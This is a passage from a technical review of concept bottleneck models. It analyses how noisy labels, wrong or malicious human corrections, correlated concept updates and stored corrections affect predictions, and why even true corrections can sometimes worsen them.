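| Concept labels flipped before training | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with every concept set to its true value |
|---|---|---|
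| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A wrong correction affects one prediction, and someone can undo it. Errors in training labels change the model's weights, so they affect every later prediction. The last column shows that even a perfect corrector can't fully make up for them. In the models trained with 40% of labels flipped, concepts that should have identified a species had lost much of their weight, and irrelevant ones had gained some.

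Noisy training labels and wrong corrections also make each other worse. When Park and colleagues entered wrong values into models trained on noisy labels, even slight errors caused a marked further loss. Perhaps these models give the right species and the runner-up closer scores, so a smaller change reverses their order.

One proposed remedy is to correct the concepts the model is least sure about. With 20% of training labels flipped, five such corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, and ten raised it to 82.0%. These corrections used the true values, though, and the robot experiment shows that a person adds little when she can only guess at the concept that most needs correcting.

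Consistent errors in training labels harm the final prediction less than random ones. Park and colleagues used ChatGPT's descriptions of each bird species as concept labels. These labels matched the usual ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, more than the models trained with 10% of labels flipped at random. This is probably because ChatGPT labelled whole species, so every crow got the same mistaken description and the model could still learn to recognise a crow by it. But a birdwatcher's accurate correction might be wrong by the definitions the model had learned, as with the renamed sparrow concepts.

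### The price of a responsive model

Researchers usually want a model that responds strongly to corrections. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested what happens to such models when the corrections are false. They compared an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model and a CBM trained with an extra term that encourages the network's internal filters to form a separate group for each concept. On pictures of birds, animals and faces, they replaced increasing numbers of concept values, first with true values and then with false ones.

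The CBM with the extra term gained more from true values than the embedding model did, and it also lost more from false ones. The linear formula explains why the two go together. The weight $w_k$ is the same whether $v_k$ is true or false, so a larger weight increases the effect of both. In a concept embedding model with a linear label predictor, the corresponding formula is

$$\Delta z = (v_k - p_k)\; u_k \cdot (c_k^+ - c_k^-),$$

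where $u_k$ holds the label predictor's weights for that concept's vector. If the vectors for "present" and "absent" contain mostly the same information about the image, their difference is small. A correction then has little effect, whether it is right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues attribute the stronger response to concept integrity, a measure of how neatly the filters are grouped by concept. Their evidence is weak. Each curve comes from a single training run, and they describe the link as an association. The ordinary CBM also had a lower integrity score than the CBM with the extra term on all three datasets, yet it responded to true values at least as strongly.

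The trade-off is more certain, since it follows from the arithmetic. It probably also applies to training methods such as RandInt. A model trained this way will tend to give a careless person's corrections as much weight as a careful person's. A probabilistic update avoids this by reducing the effect of a correction only when the person making it is unreliable.

### Corrections meant to do damage

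A malicious corrector would choose the concepts with the most effect. In a linear model, we can calculate the worst she could do. Suppose the logit $z$ is positive and she wants to make it negative. For a concept with a positive weight, the most damaging edit is to set it to 0, and for one with a negative weight, to set it to 1. The logit then falls by

$$d_k = \begin{cases} w_k\,p_k & \text{if } w_k > 0 \\ |w_k|\,(1-p_k) & \text{if } w_k < 0. \end{cases}$$

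With up to $b$ edits, she can lower the logit by at most the sum of the $b$ largest values of $d_k$. If $z$ is larger than that sum, no set of $b$ edits can reverse the prediction. In the nine-concept example, therefore, no two edits can reverse the prediction, but some set of three can. The toy arthritis model has only two concepts, each with a weight of 3, and one wrong edit can reverse most of its predictions.

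This calculation is useful as a defence because it needs only the weights and the current concept values. Software could run it before accepting any corrections, and flag an x-ray for a second reading if one false edit would change the diagnosis. For a label predictor that isn't linear, the software would have to try combinations of edits. The usual bird model has 227,920 possible sets of three concepts, which is a manageable number to test with a small label predictor. If one correction covers a whole group of concepts, such as every wing colour, the limit on corrections has to apply to groups, not single concepts.

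### Capping how much anyone is trusted

A limit on the number of edits doesn't limit the size of each one. Under a hard override, a single answer can move a concept all the way from 0 to 1. With a probabilistic update, the software can also cap the reliability it assumes for any corrector. If it never assumes that she is right more than 95% of the time, for either true value, then one answer can multiply or divide the odds of a concept by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, this is a shift of at most

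$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94.$$

The next table compares other caps. The last column gives the new value of a concept that the model had put at 0.02, after a corrector with the highest allowed reliability reports that the concept is present.

| Cap on reliability | Largest shift in log-odds | Largest possible change in the concept's value | New value after "present", from 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
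| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Hard override | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cap protects the prediction more when the model's concept probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. In the nine-concept example, suppose the model gives 0.99 to each of the seven present concepts and 0.01 to the two absent ones. With a cap of 0.95, a false "absent" lowers 0.99 only to 0.84, and the logit stays positive even if all nine answers are false. If the model instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, four false answers are enough to flip the prediction. Under a hard override, three are enough in both cases.

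The cap also limits honest corrections. The last column shows that with a cap of 0.95, the model would still treat a real spur as absent even if the person who reported it is right 99% of the time. A confident model may be wrong, so a low cap can block good corrections as well as bad ones. The best cap depends on how often the model makes confident mistakes compared with how often people deliberately give false answers, and there appear to be no published figures on deliberate false answers.

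A cap also limits what a corrector can gain by answering well for months and then lying. However good her record, one false answer can't change a concept's odds by more than a factor of about 19 (2.94 in log-odds). The cap works only if the software counts one answer per person for each concept, because two accounts that give the same false answer could together change the odds by a factor of 361. It therefore works best with a limit on edits and the checks for bad annotators described earlier.

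### What published attacks target

Most research on attacks against concept models looks at routes other than human corrections. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) examines small, deliberate changes to the input that make a model miss a concept or detect one that isn't there, and proposes including such altered inputs in training as a defence. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, showed that tampering with the concept labels in training data can plant a hidden weakness in a CBM, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence against this. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the known weaknesses but describes people's interventions as a way to correct the model's mistakes.

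No published study appears to test a person who deliberately gives false corrections to a working CBM. In the closest experiments, Park and colleagues and Huang and colleagues entered false values themselves. Park and colleagues chose the concepts at random, so their results probably understate the harm that someone who knew the weights could do with a few false corrections.

The risk from deliberately false corrections may be small when the corrector also makes the final decision. A radiologist who wanted to record a false diagnosis could write it down without changing the concepts first. False corrections are more serious when someone else relies on the model's answer, because a false diagnosis would then appear to come from the model. Showing the original concept values beside the corrected ones would make false corrections easier to notice.

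Wrong corrections are also more serious when the software saves them and reuses them on later cases. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) introduces such a system and warns that a malicious user could store wrong corrections that would affect future predictions. It adds that people can inspect the stored corrections, which may help limit the damage.

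## How a correction spreads to other concepts and later cases

The corrections described so far each change one concept in one picture, which is slow. If a model misses that a yellow warbler is yellow, it has probably got the colour of the belly, breast and underparts wrong too, and a person has to fix each of them. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that an ordinary CBM needed an average of 13 corrections per bird to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%.

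Designers have tried to reduce the work of correcting concepts in two ways. Some models use one correction to update related concepts in the same picture, and others store the correction and reuse it on similar pictures. Both work well if the correction is right. But if someone mistakes a buff bird for a yellow one, the model may also change the belly and breast to yellow, and the person is less likely to check those values because they didn't enter them.

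### Concepts that move together

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduced the stochastic CBM, which describes all the concepts in a picture with one joint distribution. It treats the concepts' logits as a multivariate Gaussian with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a mean $\mu$ that contains the model's best estimates. The covariance between two concepts is positive if the model tends to underestimate one when it underestimates the other.

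Suppose a person corrects a set of concepts $C$ by giving them the logits $z_C$. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian then gives new estimates for the remaining concepts $R$:

$$\mu_R' = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RC}\,\Sigma_{CC}^{-1}\,(z_C - \mu_C).$$

The term in brackets is the size of the correction, and the matrices in front of it determine how much the logit of each related concept changes. For example, if the logits of two concepts both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a correction that raises the first logit by 3 raises the second by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the second concept had a probability of 50% before the correction, it now has a probability of 92%.

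The corrector only said "present", so the software must choose a logit for it. In an ordinary CBM this choice affects one concept, but here it also determines how far the correction spreads. Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep the new logit inside a confidence region around the model's estimate. For a single concept, a 95% region extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so in the example the first logit could rise by at most 1.96 and the second by 1.57.

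That limit makes wrong corrections less harmful, but it depends on how unsure the model is, not on how reliable the person is, so a novice and an expert can move a concept equally far. Vandenhirtz and colleagues list as a limitation that the method doesn't handle a user's uncertainty, although people's corrections are not always right.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) showed how to add the covariance to an already trained CBM. The method freezes the original model and trains only a small module that predicts $\Sigma$, which took about 12 minutes on the bird data, compared with over two hours for a full stochastic CBM. Average accuracy over the correction curve rose from 95.5% for the ordinary CBM to 96.8%.

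Their version assigns a correction a logit that represents near-certainty. If "present" meant a probability of 99%, the logit of a concept that started at 50% would rise by 4.6, and the related concept in the example would go from 50% to 98%. This increases both the benefit of a right correction and the harm from a wrong one.

A correction can also change unlabelled variables in the model. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) added 20 such variables to the Gaussian to hold information missing from the list of concepts. On a version of the bird data with only 22 concepts, this raised accuracy from 49% to 68% before any correction. Correcting every concept to its true value raised accuracy above 90%, compared with 85% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts.

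When a person corrects a labelled concept in this model, the unlabelled variables change too. She can look at the belly and see that the model was wrong to change its colour label to yellow, but she can't check a variable that has no stated meaning. Marcou and colleagues tested only true corrections, so we don't know how much harm a false one does through these variables.

### Adding the corrector's errors to the Gaussian

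The formula above assumes that $z_C$ is exactly right. None of the three papers relaxes this assumption. The derivation here extends their work by relaxing it, which is easy with standard Gaussian conditioning.

Suppose the corrector's value is the true logit plus a random error with mean zero and covariance $N$, independent of the model's errors. For a single concept, $N$ is just the variance of her error. The corrected and the related concepts then become

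$$\mu_C' = \mu_C + \Sigma_{CC}\,(\Sigma_{CC} + N)^{-1}(z_C - \mu_C),$$

$$\mu_R' = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RC}\,(\Sigma_{CC} + N)^{-1}(z_C - \mu_C).$$

When $N = 0$, these are the original rules. Both changes shrink as $N$ grows. The results below use the same correction of +3, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8.

| Variance of the corrector's error | Corrected concept rises by | Related concept rises by |
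|---|---|---|
| 0 (taken as certain) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

In the third row, the corrector is exactly as uncertain as the model, so the corrected concept ends up halfway between their values. The related concept again receives 80% of that change.

The same model shows how spreading multiplies mistakes. If software takes the correction as certain but the corrector's error really has a variance of $\tau^2$, the average squared error of the corrected logit goes from 1 to $\tau^2$. For a related concept with correlation $\rho$, it goes from 1 to $1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2\tau^2$. Adding these up over $n$ related concepts, the total error changes by

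$$(\tau^2 - 1)(1 + n\rho^2).$$

The first factor is negative if the corrector is more precise than the model and positive if she is less precise. The second factor is always greater than 1. Spreading therefore changes how much her corrections help or harm on average, but not whether they help. With ten related concepts and a correlation of 0.8, any benefit or harm is 7.4 times as large as for the corrected concept alone.

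Including the right error variance keeps her correction from making the related concept's estimate less accurate on average. If that variance, $\tau^2$, is 2, treating her value as certain raises the concept's average squared error from 1 to 1.64, while accounting for her error lowers it to 0.79.

The matrix $N$ can also describe errors that a person repeats. Suppose she corrects both concepts in the example by +3, each with an error variance of 1. Each logit rises by 1.93 if her two errors are independent, but should rise by only 1.42 if she makes the same error on both, perhaps because the light makes the whole bird look yellow. Software that ignored the shared error would give her two corrections too much weight.

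A weakness of this approach is that people answer "present" or "absent", and a yes-or-no answer doesn't have a Gaussian error. Sensitivity and specificity describe it better. Software can carry them through to related concepts by first updating the corrected concept to $q$, as in the earlier section on updating, and then averaging:

$$P(\text{related}) = q\,P(\text{related} \mid \text{present}) + (1-q)\,P(\text{related} \mid \text{absent}).$$

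Suppose a model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.2. It gives a narrowed joint a probability of 0.9 if there is a spur and 0.4 if there isn't, or 0.5 overall. A radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 then reports a spur. Her report raises the probability of a spur to 0.67 and the probability of a narrowed joint to 0.73. A hard override, which treats her report as certain, would have raised the probability of a narrowed joint to 0.9. The calculation assumes that her answer depends only on the spur. If she also noticed the narrowing and let it influence her report, her answer is direct evidence about both concepts.

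### Learning how to adjust the other concepts

Singhi and colleagues don't assume a Gaussian. They train a small neural network, which they call a concept realignment model, to adjust the remaining concepts after each correction. Training imitates a session with a corrector:

1. The CBM predicts all the concepts in a training picture.
2. Software picks the most uncertain concept and replaces it with the dataset's label.
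3. The network reads the updated list and predicts every concept again, and training penalises it for any that are wrong.
4. Software uses the new values to choose the next concept, and the cycle repeats until it has replaced them all.

The network can't override a value that a person has entered, because software restores that value in the list after each adjustment, before the label predictor uses the list.

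The network substantially reduces the number of corrections needed. Reaching 93.9% accuracy on the bird data took about 16 corrections instead of 24, and reaching 98% on the AwA2 animal pictures took 12 instead of 19. The reduction was even larger for concept values. Cutting the error in the animal concepts to a tenth of its starting level took about 16 corrections with the network and more than 60 without it. The benefit was smaller on a set of celebrity faces with only eight concepts, which were rather noisy.

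All of these corrections were true, both in training and in the tests. The network therefore had no examples from which to learn that an entered value might be wrong, even when it contradicts everything else in the picture.

A false correction could also steer people away from the concepts it has damaged. Software uses the adjusted values to choose the next question. When the first answer was right, this avoids questions about concepts the network has already settled. But if a false "yellow" raises the probability of a yellow belly from 50% to 92%, the belly no longer looks uncertain, and the next question will be about something else.

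Training the network on some wrong answers might help. One could flip a tenth of the labels in step 2 so that the network learned to rely less on a value that conflicts with the others. The person's wrong value would still reach the label predictor, because software always puts it back. The simulated errors would also have to resemble real ones, because these networks adapt to the kind of session they were trained on. Singhi and colleagues trained one network on uncertain-first corrections and another on random ones, and the second did better on corrections in random order.

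### When the learned relations are wrong

Even a true correction can worsen the predictions of other concepts if the model has learned the wrong relations between them. On the animal data, the first few true corrections slightly worsened the overall concept predictions of Marcou and colleagues' model, which recovered only with more corrections. The ordinary stochastic CBM had the same problem on the full set of animal concepts.

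Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether concept models learn relations that are known to exist. In one test, each handwritten digit was always written in its own colour. The representations in a concept embedding model should have put each digit closest to its colour, but did not for 13% of the concepts. On the bird data, retraining the same kind of model from a different random start often gave different relations.

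These tests compared the vectors that represent concepts. They didn't cover the covariances in a stochastic CBM, which may be more stable. Raman and colleagues also prove that using relations between concepts can make corrections more effective, and they present an algorithm that fills in uncertain concepts from ones a person has labelled. But if relations change from one training run to the next, the same wrong answer could affect the belly concept in one copy of a model and the beak concept in another.

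A correct relation between concepts can also cause errors when the picture is an exception, like the black terns with white underparts. A model may reasonably learn to associate black underparts with the species' other features. When a careful person corrects a wing concept for one of these pale birds, the model could then wrongly change its prediction for the underparts to black.

The direction of a relation matters when someone asks a hypothetical question instead of making a correction. Marcou and colleagues describe earlier models that arrange the concepts in a causal graph, where a change travels along the arrows. If an injury causes swelling, learning that there is swelling makes an injury more likely. But someone who asks what the diagnosis would be if the knee were swollen doesn't want the model to infer an injury. The Gaussian update is suitable for corrections but not for hypothetical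 questions like this one.

### Limiting what doubtful concepts pass on

Unlike these models, *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept an uncertainty that controls how much that concept can influence the others. Its concept predictor returns a probability $p_i$ and an uncertainty $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each concept. The model also learns three kinds of relation between concepts. Two concepts may tend to occur together (a yellow belly and a mainly yellow bird), one may imply the other (in blood cells, coarse granules imply granularity), or they may exclude each other (a small bird and a medium-sized one).

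The model uses these relations to propose a new value for each concept. Suppose a breast colour is equally strongly linked to two other colours, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a value of 0 that somebody entered by mistake. If the model counts both fully, it proposes their average, 0.45. If it treats the second value as unreliable and ignores it, it proposes 0.9.

Three gates control this process, which the model repeats five or ten times:

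- The source gate sets how much a concept can influence others. It is $(1-u_i)\,\sigma(\beta - \gamma v_i)$, where $v_i$ measures how far the concept disagrees with its more certain neighbours, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned numbers.
- The receiver gate sets how readily a concept accepts a proposal. It opens wider if the concept is uncertain or if strong evidence contradicts it.
- The anchor gate keeps the original value of a concept that is certain and has little support from relations.

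If $u_i$ is 1, the source gate is 0 and the concept passes nothing on. The gate also partly closes for a concept that seems certain but contradicts its neighbours, so a confident correction can lose influence even if nobody has questioned it. This doesn't happen in a standard stochastic CBM or with concept realignment. The receiver gate may also move the corrected value back towards what its neighbours suggest. That would help if the person had made a slip, but it would do harm if they had correctly reported white underparts on a black tern.

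To test the gates, Sui and colleagues reversed a growing share of the concept values, from none to all, in three datasets of blood cells, birds and artificial computer login records. Averaged over all these levels, *ReCBM* predicted 57.6% of the labels correctly, compared with 36.1% for the next best model, a stochastic CBM.

When half of the values were reversed, relations without gates still repaired many of the concepts but were almost useless for predicting the label. On the blood cells, removing the gates lowered concept accuracy only from 80% to 75%, but it lowered label accuracy from 76% to 15%, which is below chance for five types of cell. On the birds, label accuracy fell from 40% to 0.3%.

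*ReCBM* would be less robust in use than these figures suggest, because the software set the uncertainty of every reversed value to 1. The experiment therefore shows how well the model recovers when the errors are already marked. A person who enters a wrong value usually believes it, so it would not be marked as uncertain. Training has the same limitation, because it reverses a tenth of the concept values but always labels them as fully uncertain.

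### Reporting doubt without a value

Because uncertainty is a separate input, a person can mark a concept as doubtful without giving the right value. A birdwatcher can't supply a better value for a bird's tail if the image doesn't show it, but she can tell that the model's value is unreliable. Answering "50%" would leave that value unchanged in the probabilistic update, whereas marking the tail as doubtful stops the value from affecting other concepts and lets those concepts change it.

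Sui and colleagues simulated this feedback by reversing half of the concept predictions and then marking more and more of the reversed ones as unreliable, without changing their values. Concept and label accuracy both rose with the number of marks on all three datasets. However, their appendix describes a different procedure for the same results, in which the simulated feedback also restored trust in some correct values, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reports of doubt alone.

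A blank does less harm than a wrong value, even when both are marked as uncertain. When Sui and colleagues blanked out half of the bird concepts by setting them to 0.5 and marked them as uncertain, the model still identified 67% of the birds correctly, compared with 40% when they reversed the values instead. This is a reason to let people leave a concept blank instead of making them guess.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the same edits twice, marking them once as reliable and once as doubtful. They started with pictures the model had classified correctly and chose edits to push it towards a particular wrong answer. This is closer to a deliberate attack than the randomly placed errors described earlier. The table shows how often the model gave the intended wrong answer.

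| False values per picture | Blood cells, marked reliable | Blood cells, marked doubtful | Birds, marked reliable | Birds, marked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 97% | 21% | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 85% | 80% | 30% |

Marking an edit as doubtful clearly limits its effect, but five false values still changed most of the blood cell predictions. One reason may be that each false value remains the starting point and changes only as much as the related concepts shift it. The blood cell model has 24 concepts, so five well-chosen edits could also remove much of the evidence needed to repair them.

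### Corrections that outlive the case

A correction can also affect pictures that the corrector never sees. The memory model in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* stores each correction with an encoding of the picture, which is the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept predictor. For a new picture, the model finds the closest stored encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction as a hard override. Otherwise, it predicts as usual.

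The researchers set the threshold as high as they could without lowering accuracy on data with known answers. In their test on birds, the memory held corrections for the original pictures, and the new pictures were blurred, darkened or otherwise altered copies. The model reused corrections on an average of 289 pictures, and its accuracy at naming the birds in them rose from 5% to 89%. It reused a correction on fewer than 1% of the pictures it had already got right.

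Reuse is riskier when the new pictures are less similar. In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits classified the digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even. Each correction in the memory was right for its own photograph, and the model reused these corrections 7,809 times on other photographs. Accuracy on those photographs rose from 40% to 61%, so more than a third of the answers were still wrong. Larger memories also made reuse slightly less accurate, probably because more new pictures fell close to a correction that didn't fit them.

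The researchers assumed that people's corrections are right. They warn about wrong entries but report no test of them. Deleting a wrong entry is much easier than undoing its effect after someone has retrained the model on it.

A wrong entry would repeat its mistake on every picture close enough to trigger it. Such errors could be common, because one entry can contain many concept values. If a person fills in ten values per entry and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, about 40% of her entries will contain at least one mistake. The mistakes may also recur where people are least likely to notice them. If a radiologist mistakes a skin fold for a spur, other x-rays with similar folds are likely to have similar encodings, so they may trigger the same entry, and the next radiologist might make the same mistake.

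The memory model relies on only the nearest entry, so other entries can't offset a mistake in it. The researchers suggest combining several similar entries in future work, which would help more with occasional slips than with errors one person makes habitually.

Another option would be to store the person's answer as evidence and give it less weight when reusing it. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, and a similar picture has the same concept value as the original 90% of the time. Her stored answer is then right for the new picture with probability

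$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

if the two kinds of error are independent. In the original picture her answer changes the odds by a factor of 9, but in the new one it should change them by only about 4.6. No published test of this seems to exist.

### What each method assumes about the corrector

| Method | What one correction can change | Assumption about the corrector |
|---|---|---|
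| Stochastic CBM | Correlated concepts in the same picture | She is right, though the model's confidence region limits the change |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM | The same | She is right and almost certain |
| Residual stochastic CBM | Correlated concepts and unlabelled variables | She is right |
| Noisy Gaussian update | Correlated concepts | Her errors have a known variance and are independent of the model's |
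| Concept realignment | Any other concept in the picture | She is always right, and corrects concepts in the order used in training |
| *ReCBM* | Related concepts, less so if the correction is doubtful | Someone can tell which values are doubtful |
| Memory model | The same concepts in similar later pictures | She is right, and her answer also fits those pictures |

Only the noisy Gaussian update and *ReCBM* can use information about the corrector's reliability, and they need it in different forms. The Gaussian update needs an error variance on the logit scale, which audited answers don't supply directly. *ReCBM* needs an uncertainty between 0 and 1, which isn't an error rate. Someone who is right 80% of the time shouldn't automatically get an uncertainty of 0.2, because the model learned its own uncertainties by being trained to predict which of its concept values were wrong. A hospital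 would have to find suitable settings by replaying verified corrections and checking which settings give the most accurate concept values.

Whichever method it uses, software should keep a person's answers separate from the values it derives from them. If she reports a yellow wing and the model then changes the belly to yellow, counting the belly as a second answer would distort her reliability record and make the wing look better supported than it is. Recording which answer each derived value came from also makes mistakes easier to undo. If she withdraws her answer about the wing, the software can restore the belly's earlier value and remove the correction from memory.

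## Why a true correction can make a prediction worse

A true correction to a concept value can make a model's prediction worse, and a false one can improve it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the person making the correction. If a radiologist changes a concept value and the model's diagnosis gets worse, she may still have read the x-ray correctly. Software that scored people by whether their corrections improved the prediction would lower its estimate of her reliability anyway.

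A true correction can make a prediction worse if it removes one of two errors that were cancelling out. The toy arthritis model gives its two concepts equal weight. Suppose a knee has a spur but no narrowing, and the arthritis is not severe. The model assigns 0.3 to the spur and 0.7 to the narrowing. These add up to the same total as the true values, so the predicted probability of severe arthritis is also the same, 0.27. If the radiologist corrects only the spur, the probability rises to 0.75. If she then corrects the narrowing, it returns to 0.27.

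Chance can also make a prediction worse after a true correction. Suppose half of all knees have a spur, and severe arthritis affects 80% of those with one and 20% of those without. An ideal model with no information about the spur gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.5. When the radiologist correctly reports no spur, the model lowers this to 0.2, but one in five of these patients has severe arthritis. For them, the log loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) rises from 0.69 to 1.61. Averaged over all patients, it falls from 0.69 to 0.50. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show that giving an ideal model a true concept value never raises its average log loss, but can raise the loss on single cases. A few worse predictions are therefore weak evidence against a corrector.

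Real models are not ideal, and true corrections can raise even their average loss. Research on this problem has focused on leakage and incomplete concept sets.

### Leakage and missing concepts

A concept set is incomplete if the image contains information about the label that the listed concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a list for classifying animals that omits "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles. In symbols, the set is incomplete if

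$$I(Y; X \mid C) > 0,$$

where $I$ is the information that the image $X$ adds about the label $Y$ once the true concept values $C$ are known.

Correcting the listed concepts can't supply one that isn't on the list. In the robot task described earlier, one list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Skirzyński and colleagues found that when every listed concept was set to its true value, the CBM correctly classified 77% of the robots with unlisted foot shapes, compared with 92% of the rest. With a list that described feet more generally, the figures were 91% and 93%.

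Leakage means that the model's representation of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$, carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to estimate the probability that each digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using data that contained neither. A second network then had to decide from those two probabilities alone whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels were "not 4" and "not 5" for every digit, so they could not help with this task, yet the second network was right 69% of the time. The probabilities depend on how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which is a clue to which digit it is.

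Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three properties, but the model had concepts for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of those two scored 0.875. A CBM trained jointly on the same two concepts scored 0.999, because its concept values also carried information about the third property.

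A correction deletes this extra information. Suppose either a bone spur or worn cartilage causes severe arthritis, but only the spur is on the list. Joint training has taught the model to raise the spur value slightly when cartilage is worn, and the label predictor computes $\sigma(-5 + 20p_{\text{spur}})$.

| Knee | Severe arthritis? | Model's spur value | Predicted probability of severe arthritis | After setting the spur to its true value |
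|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spur, healthy cartilage | No | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| No spur, worn cartilage | Yes | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Spur | Yes | 0.9 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

For the second knee, the true answer "absent" raises the loss from 0.05 to 5.0, even though the radiologist agreed with the model, whose value of 0.4 already meant that a spur was unlikely. A colleague who wrongly reported a spur would have raised the predicted probability of severe arthritis above 0.99. Software that judged the two answers by the resulting prediction would therefore score the colleague's higher.

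Updating the model's value instead of overriding it hardly helps. If the radiologist has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, her answer of "no spur" moves the spur value from 0.4 to 0.13, and the probability of severe arthritis still falls to 0.08. The update assumes that the model's values are calibrated, but here none of the knees with a value of 0.4 has a spur.

One remedy is to train models to leak less. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these models on birds rose steadily as researchers corrected more groups of concepts, and that they were more accurate overall than the other CBMs compared. However, the usual bird concepts identify the species almost perfectly when all of them are correct. Espinosa Zarlenga is concerned with incomplete concept lists, which he considers the normal case. With such a list, a model that can't leak must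 lose accuracy, so he argues for keeping "benign" leakage, where the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct it.

### Harm on the way to a full correction

A common way to allow leakage is to give the label predictor some extra numbers from the image, called a residual, alongside the concepts. Corrections leave the residual unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for benign leakage, which for this kind of model amount to the following:

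- Sufficiency: the residual contains everything the image shows about the label that the listed concepts don't.
- Localisation: information about a listed concept stays in that concept's own value and doesn't spread into the residual.

He also proposed a training method that adds the loss measured after setting every concept to its true value.

In a later paper that he co-wrote, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed that the two conditions are not enough. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

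$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the average loss after setting the concepts in $S$ to their true values and $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss with no corrections. Harm is full if $S$ contains every listed concept and partial if it contains only some. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few people will check hundreds of concepts.

The theorem shows that when a model's concept predictor sometimes makes mistakes, correcting a concept can do any amount of harm, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs a model whose residual can be interpreted correctly only together with the concept value the model itself predicted, even when that value is wrong.

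Suppose a severity score is one point for a spur plus ten for worn cartilage, which isn't on the list. The residual records only whether the model's spur value and the cartilage match, meaning that both show a problem or neither does. The label predictor infers the cartilage's state from the spur value and this record. The table shows this for a knee with healthy cartilage and a spur that the model missed.

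| | Spur | Residual | Cartilage, as worked out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Present | | Healthy | 1 |
| Before correction | Absent | Match | Healthy | 0 |
| After correction | Present | Match | Worn | 11 |

The true correction increases the error from one point to ten. If the model misreads the spur in 1% of knees, correcting every misreading raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The residual lacks only about 8% of the information about cartilage that sufficiency requires. That gap shrinks if the model makes fewer mistakes, and the harm from correcting a mistake grows if cartilage is given more points.

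Verghese and colleagues designed this model to fail rather than training it. It shows that the two conditions can't guarantee safe corrections, but not that harm is common. They first measured how common harm is on artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and 15 unlisted ones. Without special training, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the five concepts were harmful. Models also tended to show more full harm when the unlisted concepts mattered more for the label.

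The researchers then chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird dataset. The sets left out varying amounts of information about the species. They trained models with a residual on each set and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. When training also minimized the loss on fully corrected cases, the same corrections lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

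To keep true corrections from making predictions worse, Verghese and colleagues added a monotonic penalty. During training, software corrects a random selection of concepts, then corrects one more, and penalises the model if the last correction raises the loss on a picture. With this penalty, the share of correction orders with a harmful step fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. The largest partial harm, averaged over the 80 sets, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%.

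The 91.2% figure overstates the problem, because even a tiny rise in loss counted as harm. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability that the model typically gives the right species by only about half a percent. Some of the "true" values were probably false, because the experiment used the workers' original labels for each picture. The artificial data didn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that true corrections can do harm.

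### When less harm means less help

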